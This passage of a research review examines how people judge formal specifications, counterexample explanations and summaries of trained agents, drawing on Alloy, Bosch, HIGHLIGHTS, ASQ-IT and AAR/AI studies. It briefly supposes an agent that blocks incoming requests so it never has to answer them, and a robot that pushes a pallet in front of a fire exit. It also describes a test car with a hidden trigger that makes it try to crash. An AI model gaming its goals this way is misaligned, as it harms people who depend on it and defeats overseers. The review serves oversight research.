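Short witnesses are quick to read, but an owner who saw only the shortest ones would see only wins. Every shortest run that satisfies the formula above ends at the goal, because Blue needs at least eight moves to the right and four moves up, and a run with only those 12 moves must finish in column 8, row 4.

Researchers have studied a similar choice in *model finders*, programs such as Alloy that produce examples satisfying a specification or counterexamples to a claim about it. *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of choosing what Alloy displays. A *minimal* example would no longer satisfy the specification if anything were removed from it. A *maximal* example is as large as possible within a size limit.

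The participants were students in an advanced logic course at Brown University. They had specified a scheme that frees computer memory by counting the references to each memory cell and freeing the cell when its count reaches zero. The scheme fails if unused cells refer to one another in a cycle, because their counts never reach zero. Students looked at counterexamples containing such cycles and then had to write a constraint that banned cycles of every size.

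| | Minimal counterexamples | Maximal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary Alloy | 28 | 10 |
| Banned all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Banned only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

Most of the students stopped using the minimal display, and many told the staff that the new output frustrated them. Too few students stayed in either group to determine which display worked better, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

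Some students banned only cells that refer to themselves. A self-reference is the smallest cycle, so minimal counterexamples drew attention to it. The first maximal counterexample contained longer cycles as well as three self-references, but the self-references were easier to see. Alloy draws a cycle of two cells as one line with an arrowhead at each end, which is easy to miss. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, which reports a series of crowdsourced studies, also found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

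Danas and colleagues also tested whether highlighting the responsible parts of a specification helps students repair it. The specification wrongly kept a cat out of a club. One group saw an *unsat core*, a set of clauses that together make the cat's membership impossible. The other saw *provenance*, the clauses that explain why the cat is missing from one particular example. With the core, 22 of 28 students chose the right repair, compared with 23 of 35 with provenance. Six students in the provenance group chose a repair that would have damaged another part of the specification, while nobody in the unsat-core group did. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra clause in the core made students think about the specification as a whole.

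Online workers who read simpler specifications in English did better with provenance than with an unsat core. On one puzzle, 54 percent of those shown provenance identified the rule responsible, compared with 18 percent of those shown an unsat core. On another, the figures were 73 and 43 percent. Provenance highlighted only one rule in the first puzzle, yet almost half of the workers who saw it blamed a different one.

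A later paper, *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), tested whether people learn more from a mixture of allowed and forbidden examples than from allowed examples alone. The 848 online workers in the study never saw the specification itself. They had to infer its rules from a display of examples, usually 12, and then classify eight new examples as allowed or forbidden. In some displays all the examples were allowed, while in others four were clearly labeled *near misses*, each of which broke one of the rules the workers were meant to infer. The table gives average scores on the first test for workers who saw one example at a time.

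| Puzzle | Allowed examples only | Allowed examples and near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that sing while eating | 69% | 77% |
| Creatures that cook a family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route between stations | 72% | 76% |

Only the difference for the family dinner was statistically significant. Showing three or six allowed examples together, instead of one at a time, neither helped nor hurt.

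The two puzzles about creatures have the same logical structure, but the first uses "sings to" where the second uses "is a parent of". People already know that nobody can be their own parent, which probably made some rules of the second puzzle easier to guess. On a harder puzzle about a town with roads, bike paths and several professions, 29 workers who saw near misses scored 45 percent on the first test and 55 percent on the second, about what they would have scored by guessing.

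Near misses show the boundary between the behavior a specification allows and the behavior it forbids. They could help an owner notice that a rule is too strict, as with the technician who walks up to a stopped robot. To find rules that are too lax, Hurley and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a program shows people a varied set of runs that barely satisfy the formula, meaning their robustness is just above zero.

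This approach could miss the warehouse run with the blocked fire exit, which scores the same as the harmless run. The owner would be more likely to see the problem if the program also varied things the formula leaves out, such as where the pallet ends up.

### From judging a formula to judging a trace

To judge a specification, readers have to imagine the runs it allows and decide whether each is acceptable. A trace reviewer only has to decide whether a run is acceptable, because the search supplies the run. Almost anyone who saw run E on a grid would notice that blue never reaches the goal. Reviewers' catch rate on traces could therefore be much higher than the 45 and 65 percent accuracy in these experiments. The low scores are a good reason to show owners some traces before they approve a formula, but they don't measure how many problems the owners would then catch.

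Siu and colleagues reanalyzed data from studies in which Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, a relative of STL, to judge whether a single trace satisfied a formula. These participants scored higher than the capture-the-flag participants, but they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. They did worse on traces that violated the formula, and in one of the three rounds their correct answers on such traces did not significantly outnumber their wrong ones. A program can check a trace against a formula without error. Reviewers have to decide whether a run is wanted, which these studies did not measure.

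Reviewing real traces may also be harder than these games suggest. Participants in the games knew the rule for winning, and only positions on a small grid mattered. A warehouse reviewer also has to notice the pallet and know why its position matters. Even when a trace plainly fails, the reviewer may need an explanation of the cause.

Whether reviewers can tell what a specification permits also depends a lot on which traces they see. In the second experiment, some participants drew good traces themselves and still approved specifications that allowed blue to lose. Neither experiment showed participants traces that a program had selected to reveal what a specification allows.

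## Explaining a single counterexample to an engineer

Anyone can look at the table for run B and find the moment when the robot comes too close to a person. Real counterexamples are usually much longer. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (Horak, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) describes a counterexample that took 140 lines of text for an arbiter, a small circuit that lets two processes take turns with a shared resource.

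Much of the work on explaining such traces comes from *model checking*, in which a program checks every possible run of a model of the system rather than a sample. A model checker's counterexamples are also traces, so an engineer can often use the same methods to explain counterexamples found by falsification.

### Red dots on the values that caused the failure

An engineer with a failing trace first wants to know when the rule failed and which of its conditions was responsible. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, treat the trace as a table of yes-or-no values, with an entry for each variable at each time step. They answer both questions by putting a red dot on every entry that caused the first failure.

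Their definition of a cause adapts one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An entry is *critical* if flipping it alone would undo the failure. An entry $v$ is a *cause* if it is critical already, or would become critical after flipping some set $A$ of other entries that also count against the formula. Write $\pi_A$ for the trace $\pi$ with the entries in $A$ flipped. Then $v$ is a cause of the failure of $\varphi$ if, for some $A$ (possibly empty),

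$$\pi_A \text{ still violates } \varphi, \quad\text{but}\quad \pi_{A \cup \{v\}} \text{ does not.}$$

Applying this to run B requires replacing each distance with a yes or no for whether its condition holds. The person condition is false only at second 30. Changing that entry would undo the violation, so it gets a dot. The shelf condition is false from second 0 to second 40, but those entries get no dots because changing them would not undo the violation.

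The set $A$ matters when two things go wrong at once. Suppose the rule also required a warning light to stay on, and the light was off at second 30. The run would still break the rule if only the distance or only the light were corrected, so neither entry is critical. Each becomes critical once the other is corrected, so both get dots.

Computing the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues therefore use a faster algorithm that never misses a cause but sometimes puts a dot where there is no cause. IBM built the dots into its verification software, RuleBase PE. For a rule without nested timing conditions, the computation took under 2 seconds on traces of up to 5,000 steps. A more complicated rule took 70 seconds on 1,000 steps. Beer and colleagues write that the dots substantially speed up understanding, but they base this on experience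 with users and give no measurements.

The method uses only the trace and the formula, so a variable that the formula doesn't mention can't get a dot. In run B, the robot's speed and the person's path stay unmarked, even though they would show whether the robot cut a corner or a technician walked up to it.

### The nearest run that passes

Another way to explain a failure is to show how little would have to change to avoid it. Groce (2004), in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, describes a tool that takes a failing run of a C program and searches for the most similar run that satisfies the specification. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analyzed causes by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Groce replaces possible worlds with runs of a program and defines the distance between runs $a$ and $b$ as

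$$d(a,b) = \sum_i \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ give variable } i \text{ the same value} \\ 1 & \text{if they give it different values} \end{cases}$$

Each assignment to a variable counts separately, so the distance is simply the number of values that differ.

Run A is a passing run to compare with run B, which fails. They differ in four values in the table, the distances to the person at seconds 30, 40, 50 and 60, so $d = 4$. Groce's tool then discards differences that aren't needed to satisfy the rule. Putting run B's values at seconds 40, 50 and 60 into run A would still leave every distance above half a meter, so the tool discards those three differences. The only one left is at second 30, when the person is 0.3 meters away in run B and 0.9 meters away in run A.

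So far the comparison gives the same answer as the red dot. It becomes more informative when the traces include what led up to that moment. If the robot slows down before a corner in the nearest passing run, the engineer has a reason to examine the control software. If the person sets off two seconds later instead, the engineer may blame the person. Groce notes that many passing runs can be equally close, so the search's choice of which one to show the engineer may be arbitrary.

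The nearest passing run can also fail to explain the fault. Groce tried the tool on a 173-line component of TCAS, the older aircraft collision avoidance system, after somebody had deliberately changed a "greater than or equal to" into a "greater than". The counterexample went through 90 states and broke a rule that forbade a certain action whenever a certain condition held. The nearest passing run changed an input so that the condition no longer held. Groce told the tool to keep the condition true and searched again. In the new explanation, the first computed value to change was on the faulty line. Four of the five faulty versions that Groce analyzed in detail needed added assumptions of this kind.

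Groce scored the explanations by the share of the program that a reader could skip, assuming the reader recognizes a faulty line on sight, which real engineers don't always do. The final explanations scored 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 for the raw counterexamples.

Computed scores can also fail to separate good explanations from arbitrary ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) measures how often altered runs are valid counterfactuals in environments with 15 to 19 obstacles. With a budget of 100 simulation runs, both its method and a random method scored 1.0 in most settings. The paper also compares how far the altered runs are from the originals, which is closer to what Groce wanted to minimize.

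### Cutting what the formula does not need

The simplest way to shorten a trace is to stop it at the first failure. In one example from Beer and colleagues, the model checker extended its search 20 steps at a time, so the trace continued well past the failure at step 12. An engineer can likewise drop everything after second 30 from run B, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation of an "always" requirement. This doesn't work for an "eventually" requirement, because showing that a robot failed to reach the shelf within 60 seconds takes all 60 seconds.

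The engineer can also drop variables. Run B's violation doesn't involve the shelf distance, so only one number has to remain, 0.3 meters at second 30. That number proves the violation but is useless for judging it, because a robot that had stopped for a technician would produce the same number.

Rensink (2026), in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, raises a related objection to minimal evidence. When a run is offered as proof that one condition holds until another becomes true, the smallest sufficient record shows the first condition at every step before the last, and the second condition only at the last step. A reader can't tell whether the second condition was true earlier, in which case a shorter run would have been enough. Rensink puts the missing values back and calls the result "natural" evidence. The argument is plausible but rests on Rensink's judgment, not on a test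 with readers. Danas and colleagues' study offers some indirect support, since logic students in it gave up on minimal counterexamples.

### Why a witness is harder to explain

Run C, in which the robot pushes a pallet in front of the fire exit, satisfies the formula. The red-dot algorithm therefore returns an empty set, because there is no failure to explain. Looking for the nearest passing run doesn't help either, because that is run C itself.

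A program could instead explain why the formula holds. Satisfying $\varphi$ is the same as violating "not $\varphi$", so the red-dot method could mark the causes of that violation. For run C, it would mark the robot's arrival at the shelf and its distance from the nearest person throughout the run. It would mark the same things for run A. It would not mark the pallet, because no clause mentions it.

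Engineers who use model checkers have long known that a pass can mislead. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* describes a growing concern that a system may pass because of an error in the specification or the model. One common check looks for *vacuity*, where the specification holds for a trivial reason. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant". If nobody ever sends a request, the system satisfies the rule without granting anything.

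In 1997 Beer and colleagues described a way to detect vacuous passes in a limited class of formulas and to produce *interesting witnesses* for non-vacuous ones. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* presents a more general method. For the rule about requests, an interesting witness is a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. A program can find one by looking for a counterexample to "no request is ever sent". If the system satisfies the original rule, that run will also contain the grant.

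Searching for an interesting witness, a run that satisfies a rule in a non-trivial way, can expose some intent violations. Suppose an agent must answer every request and learns to block incoming requests so that it never has to answer any. The agent satisfies the rule, but the search program would find no run in which a request arrives and is answered, so an engineer would have a reason to investigate.

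A vacuity check helps much less with the fire exit, because it makes sure that examples exercise what the formula mentions, and the formula doesn't mention pallets. Run C is already an interesting witness in the ordinary sense. It exercises both parts of the formula, since the robot starts far from the shelf and reaches it, and passes a person at a distance of 0.9 meters. Showing run C to the owner could still help if the display includes the pallet and the exit.

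### Thirteen engineers at Bosch

Few researchers have tested explained counterexamples on working engineers. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, followed by an experiment with 13 who knew some formal methods. Three of the 13 rated themselves as novices, three as experts, and the rest in between.

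Designers divide a car system's requirements among its components. A model checker can test whether the whole system will always meet its requirements if each component meets its own. If it won't, the model checker produces a counterexample. The engineers had to work out from the counterexample which requirements conflicted.

All 13 engineers began with a simple airbag system and the model checker's raw output, a long formula and a list of variable values for each state. The researchers had highlighted the conflicting parts of the formula, which a model checker would not do. Within fifteen days, the same engineers watched a video about the explanation method and moved on to an electronic power steering system, a real Bosch product with two redundant channels, one of which should be in control while the other stands by.

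The output for the steering system included an explanation that named the conflicting requirements in structured English, along with the components they belonged to. It also marked the third state of the counterexample as faulty, showing that the primary channel was "Passive" when it should have been "Master".

| Engineers, out of 13 | Raw output, airbag | Explained output, power steering |
|---|---|---|
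| Identified both conflicting components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Identified only some of them | 1 | 4 |
| Gave the correct reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct repair | 4 | 9 |
| Described the correct behavior in place of the faulty state | 4 | 7 |
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Agreed that the output made them confident in their understanding | 6 | 13 |

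For the airbag, Kaleeswaran and colleagues report reasons and repairs only for the five engineers who identified at least some of the conflicting requirements. Four of the five got both right.

The explanation named the conflicting requirements, so an engineer could identify them by matching the text to a list. The improvement in identifying requirements is therefore limited evidence that the engineers understood the problem. The results for giving the reason and proposing a repair are better evidence, because those tasks required more thought.

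All 13 participants agreed that the explanation made them more confident, but four did not propose a correct repair. A reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again. All 13 also agreed that the explanation saved time, but this is their opinion rather than a measurement.

The study's biggest weakness is its fixed order. Everyone saw raw output first and explained output second, so practice alone could have produced some of the improvement. The two kinds of output also covered different systems, with raw output for the airbag and explained output for the steering. Seven engineers rated the steering system as difficult, compared with two for the airbag, which should have made the explanation look less helpful. The highlighting added to the raw output should have had the same effect. The data can't separate these opposing effects.

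Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues acknowledged before the experiment, in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), that it would have no control group. They thought it unrealistic to find 30 to 40 suitable engineers in one company. Even with 13 engineers, they could have had about half start with the explained output and swapped which system came with the explanation. The comparison would have been noisy but fairer.

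Two of the engineers said that repairing the conflict was still hard with the explanation. Of the nine who gave an opinion on using the method in their own projects, four were positive, and most of the others said it didn't fit their current tools and processes.

### Six experts and rules that compare runs

Some failures can't be seen in the trace of a single run. A *hyperproperty* is a rule about how several runs relate to each other. For example, if two runs receive the same public inputs but different secrets, their public outputs should be the same, or an observer could learn something about the secret. A counterexample to this rule is a pair of runs, each of which may look normal alone.

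Horak and colleagues built HyperVis, a tool for such pairs of runs. It shows the formula, a diagram of the system, a table of both runs, a compact timeline and a short text explanation. A causal analysis finds a minimal set of values that caused the violation, and the tool highlights them in all five views. The user can also step through both runs together or hide irrelevant values. In one example from a chip-to-chip communication protocol, the table had 680 columns. Filtering reduced it to one output, which differed between the two runs at step 6.

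Six people with substantial knowledge of model checking tried the tool in sessions of about an hour. They worked on three examples:

- A simulated drone should have entered an emergency state when it reached a boundary, but its design contained an error. Participants had to find the error and propose a repair.
- The drone's design was now correct, but the formula was wrong. Participants had to find the mistake and edit the formula.
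- A larger system violated a rule against two processes using a resource at the same time. The counterexample had 29 steps and 50 propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. Participants only had to describe the violation.

All six participants identified the violations and faults correctly in the time available. Horak and colleagues did not ask them to find or repair the cause of the largest violation, and the tool couldn't draw the system's diagram at that size. Several participants wished they had the diagram. The result shows that experts could locate a violation among 50 propositions when the relevant values were highlighted, but not that they could trace it to a design error. No group worked from plain text, so the sessions can't show how much the tool improved accuracy.

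The example with the wrong formula comes closest to reviewing for intent, because participants had to recognize that the fault was in the specification, not the drone. But they knew there was a fault to find, and the researchers had introduced them to the system and the specification beforehand.

### Explaining a violation and noticing an unwanted run

In the Bosch and HyperVis studies, a program had already detected a problem before participants looked. They had to locate, explain or repair it. They didn't have to sort acceptable runs from unwanted ones, so neither study gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for intent violations. Groce states that the user must decide whether a counterexample shows a real error or a badly written specification before the error is explained.

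Recent experiments on related kinds of explanation have mostly collected opinions. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people saw six puzzling smart-home scenes, such as a device behaving unexpectedly, and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one (what would have had to be different) and no explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactual explanations of automated classifications for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. These opinions can show which explanations people like. They are a poor measure of understanding, since all 13 Bosch engineers felt more confident with the explanation but only nine proposed a correct repair.

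A better explanation of the formula could raise or lower the catch rate. A reviewer who quickly sees why run C satisfies the formula might use the time saved to look around the rest of the warehouse. But the highlights would draw attention to the shelf and the person, and a filter like the one in HyperVis would hide the pallet as irrelevant. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to show reviewers a mix of harmless and unwanted witnesses, with highlights for some reviewers and plain traces for others, and count what each group caught.

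## Finding faults in game-playing and driving agents

Someone deciding whether to rely on a trained agent may have hours of recordings and, unlike an engineer with a counterexample, not know whether they contain a failure. Watching everything takes too long, so a program or the reviewer has to choose what to watch. A program can group whole runs and compare the groups, but in the studies of games and simulated driving below, people looked at short clips or single decisions.

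The agents in these studies learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favor actions that lead to more reward. The designer of a reward, like the designer of a formula, can leave out something that matters.

### Clips chosen by the agent's own estimates

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that compiles a short video of an agent, much as a scouting agency compiles clips of an athlete. The program looks for moments when the choice of action makes a big difference. It relies on the agent's own estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward it will get if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst actions:

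$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the warehouse owner trains the robot with a reward for reaching the shelf quickly and a penalty for coming too close to people. After training, the robot might make the following estimates in two situations (the numbers are invented).

| Situation | Estimates for each action | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A person is crossing the aisle | Stop: 40. Turn back: 31. Drive on: −60 | 40 − (−60) = 100 |
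| A pallet is in the way, near the fire exit | Push it aside: 38. Drive around it: 37. Wait: 35 | 38 − 35 = 3 |

The robot will push the pallet every time, because that action has the highest estimate. But the situation scores only 3, so a program that keeps the highest-scoring moments will fill the video with people crossing aisles instead. The score is low because the owner left fire exits out of the reward, and the robot's estimates for the three actions therefore differ only by a few seconds of travel. The same omission causes the robot's habit and keeps it out of the video.

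The habit could still appear in a clip by chance. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 simulations and kept five clips. Each clip was 40 steps long and ended ten steps after the important moment. If a person crossed the aisle just after the robot had pushed a pallet, the clip might include both.

Amir and Amir also tested a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that avoids near-duplicates. It compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the video and keeps the more important one. This leaves room for less important situations that look different from the rest. The pallet would have a better chance of appearing, but any similar scene with a score above 3 could still replace it.

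To test the videos, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Online workers watched videos of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better player.

In the first experiment, 40 people were correct significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play. In the easiest comparison, the early clips were misleading, apparently because the best agent took more risks at the start. HIGHLIGHTS also beat randomly chosen clips overall, but for individual pairs of agents, the difference was significant only between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs. The variant that avoids near-duplicates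 improved results further for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents.

People's confidence didn't always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't account for what a summary leaves out because they don't know about it.

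These experiments show that a few well-chosen clips help people recognize skill, but not whether the clips help people notice unwanted behavior. The better agent was just the one with the higher score, and a robot that blocks fire exits could score higher than one that doesn't. Amir and Amir acknowledge the related problem that a poorly trained agent may not recognize the situations people consider important.

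Later work has kept to similar tasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such summaries as a way to give an overview of an agent's strengths and weaknesses. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and matched summaries to a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted agent and an agent that acted at random. Telling a random agent from a purposeful one is much easier than noticing a single bad habit in an agent that otherwise works well.

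In a study with 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents work together. According to the paper, showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately can mislead, because the agents may not behave that way in combination. Two warehouse robots with individually harmless routines could still block an aisle when they work together.

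### Asking for particular clips

A reviewer who suspects that a robot mishandles pallets would rather ask for clips of pallets than wait for a pallet to appear. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for such requests. The user fills in menus that describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the tool finds matching clips in a library of recorded runs.

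Their main example is a simulated car on a four-lane highway. An expert first writes a list of conditions that a program can check in every frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The tool turns the user's choices into a formula in linear temporal logic. Let $\varphi_s$ describe the start, $\varphi_e$ the end, and $\varphi_c$ a condition that must stay true along the way. The formula is

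$$(\varphi_s \wedge \varphi_c) \wedge X(\varphi_c \; U \; \varphi_e)$$

where $X$ means "from the next frame" and $U$ means "until". Other menu choices require the condition to change during the clip.

Suppose a user asks for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car in between. The library contains this invented recording:

| Frame | Lane | Behind another car? |
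|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | No |

The program reads forward until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, which is frame 6. It then reads backward until it reaches a frame where that clip could begin, which is frame 3. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search continues from frame 7. The program reads each recording at most twice, so even a large library is quick to search.

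People with no training in logic learned to use the menus in about ten minutes. Amitai and colleagues gave 40 online workers six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 percent answered correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

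The people who judged capture-the-flag formulas did much worse, but they had to consider every run a formula allowed, whereas an ASQ-IT user only has to describe one kind of clip. A badly written query also does less harm than a badly written specification, because the user sees the wrong clips and can try again.

### Thirteen students and a car that starts to crash

Amitai and colleagues then tested whether the tool helps people diagnose a faulty agent. They made each faulty car by joining two trained drivers. The first drove normally until a *trigger* occurred, and then the second took over. In one car the second driver preferred the top lane, and in the other it tried to hit other cars. The crashing car's trigger was being in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen.

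The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewer with 40 clips in order of importance. They worked through three tasks, thinking aloud in an interview with one of the researchers:

1. For the car that preferred the top lane, they chose the trigger from four options and described how the car's behavior changed.
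2. For the car that tried to crash, they watched two clips, were told what the fault was and suggested possible triggers.
3. They used their tool to check those suggestions and gave a final answer.

In the first task, all eight ASQ-IT users found the right trigger by requesting clips of one option after another. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for the options to appear, and based their answers mainly on which option they had seen most often.

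The table gives the results for the crashing car. A score of 3 means the participant named only the exact trigger, and a score of 0 means the answer was unrelated to the trigger.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Included the exact trigger in their first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
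| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Three of the four HIGHLIGHTS users who had suggested the right trigger gave it up for a vaguer one. To confirm that both the lane and the other car mattered, they needed clips of the agent in lane 2 with no car below it, and clips of it above a car in another lane. ASQ-IT users could ask for those clips. A HIGHLIGHTS user who watched more than 100 clips complained that seeing the same behavior repeatedly didn't help rule anything out. HIGHLIGHTS also tended to show moments close to a crash, which didn't always include the trigger.

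The explanation is convincing, but the numbers are too small to establish how much the tool helped. If the choice of tool made no difference, a split at least as favorable to ASQ-IT as the observed one (four of eight against one of five) would occur about 32 percent of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS users also began with better guesses, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

The menus were well suited to this fault because its trigger combined a lane with the position of another car, and the menus offered both. Some participants suspected that speed was the trigger, but they couldn't have checked because the menus had no option for speed. In the warehouse, a reviewer could ask for blocked exits only if the expert had thought to define "a pallet is in front of an exit", and an expert who had thought of that could have put it in the specification. A broader condition such as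 "a pallet moves" would be more useful, because a reviewer watching those clips might notice a blocked exit without having suspected a problem.

Participants also knew from the start that each car had a fault, and they knew the second car was trying to crash before they looked for its trigger. The study therefore measured how well people find the cause of an obvious fault. It can't show how often reviewers would catch a car's subtly unwanted behavior among many acceptable runs.

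### Seven steps borrowed from the army

Reviewers may also need help deciding what to do with each clip. A team at Oregon State University came to this view over a series of studies, which Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarize in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. In the first study, 124 people watched an agent play a simple tank game. Some saw a map of the agent's attention, some a chart of its expected rewards, some both, and some neither.

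Only the people who saw both described how the agent made decisions significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, how well people predicted the agent's next move varied widely between decisions. The team next built an agent that plans by predicting how a game will unfold, so that its predictions could serve as explanations. In a study with 22 people, the 11 who saw those predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who didn't. But participants still had to work out for themselves how to use the explanations, so the team designed a procedure for using them.

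The US Army developed the *after-action review* in the 1970s to discuss how a training exercise had gone. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for one person assessing an agent with the help of a facilitator. It has seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the setting and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
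3. Before watching the next part of the run, the reviewer says what should happen.
4. The reviewer watches it and describes what did happen.
5. The reviewer explains why it happened, with the help of an explanation from the agent.
6. The reviewer says whether they would let the agent make this decision for them, and what they would change.
7. At the end, the reviewer sums up what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

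Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the run. Step 3 looks especially useful for finding intent violations, because reviewers state their expectations before the recording can influence them. A reviewer who has just written "drive around the pallet" is more likely to object when the robot pushes the pallet toward the fire exit.

### Ten bugs in a StarCraft II agent

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports the main test of the procedure, an experiment with 65 people. Every participant had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI or machine learning. A coin flip assigned 33 of them to the after-action review and 32 to a less structured review. The online sessions lasted about two hours.

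Participants watched two agents play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player buys buildings that produce soldiers, who march down one of two lanes and attack the enemy's base. The agent under review chooses each purchase by predicting what the battlefield will look like after each option and how likely the agent would then be to win. Participants could see part of this reasoning as a branching diagram and had to find mistakes in it.

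Khanna and colleagues used the agent's own errors as the bugs. They ran scripts to find cases that broke the rules of the game, confirmed them by hand, and selected ten, five at each of two decisions. In one, the agent predicts 21 friendly marines in a lane where its buildings could have produced at most four. In another, a damaged base recovers its health, which the game doesn't allow. People in early trials rarely found the original bugs, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten.

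Both groups saw the same game and diagram, and both predicted the agent's next purchases before watching them, so the experiment didn't test whether predicting helps. People in the after-action group had to answer more questions, including why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label each problem they reported. The other group only described what had happened, then searched the diagram in any order and described the problems they found.

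| Average per person | With after-action review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten bugs | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, five bugs in predicted battlefields | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, five bugs in predicted outcomes | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Recall includes partial credit here. A participant earned half the credit for a bug by marking the right place in the diagram and the other half by describing the bug correctly. On average, participants who used the procedure earned credit equivalent to 2.3 bugs out of ten, while the others earned 0.8.

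Khanna and colleagues write that people using the procedure were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug. That figure is an *odds ratio* of 5.9. The odds of finding a bug are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, so an odds ratio is usually larger than the ratio of the chances themselves. For example, if 8 percent of people find a bug without the procedure, their odds are 8 to 92, or about 0.087. Multiplying by 5.9 gives odds of about 0.51, which is a chance of about 34 percent, roughly four times as high as 8 percent. Average recall was about three times as high with the procedure as without it.

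The after-action group did better on each of the ten bugs. Nobody in the other group found bug 6, the only one the researchers had not exaggerated. In that bug, one marine is missing from a lane in one of three predictions that should match. With only one unexaggerated bug, the experiment can't show how much recall depends on how obvious a fault is. Among the other nine, the researchers saw no pattern between how much a bug was exaggerated and how well people did on it.

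People using the procedure found more bugs and had higher precision, so reporting more problems doesn't fully explain the gain. But they also spent significantly more time on both decisions. The benefit could have come from the extra time, the questions, the fixed order, the labels or some combination. People whose labels named a general idea, such as "bad prediction" or "nexus health" (a nexus is a base), tended to score higher. Labeling may have helped them recognize a pattern, or people who understood the game better may have written better labels.

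A recall of 23 percent is low, given that the faults broke game rules the reviewers had just learned in a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. Khanna and colleagues partly blame the time limit, and they deliberately didn't define what counted as a bug. They also trimmed the diagram to parts that contained bugs, so reviewers had less to search than in practice. But reading a diagram of predictions is harder than watching an agent act, and a person could easily overlook a miscounted marine in a diagram but notice a robot pushing a pallet across a doorway.

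The precision figures are harder to apply because the researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but gave credit only for the ten chosen bugs. Some of the uncredited reports may have been reasonable objections to the agent's strategy, which could be the most valuable reports for someone reviewing an agent for unwanted behavior.

The researchers had first found the bugs with scripts, so a program could have caught this kind of mistake without a reviewer. No such script exists for intent violations, and nobody has repeated the experiment with them. To do so, researchers could ask people who know a task well to review runs that break none of its written rules.

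### A hand in front of the camera

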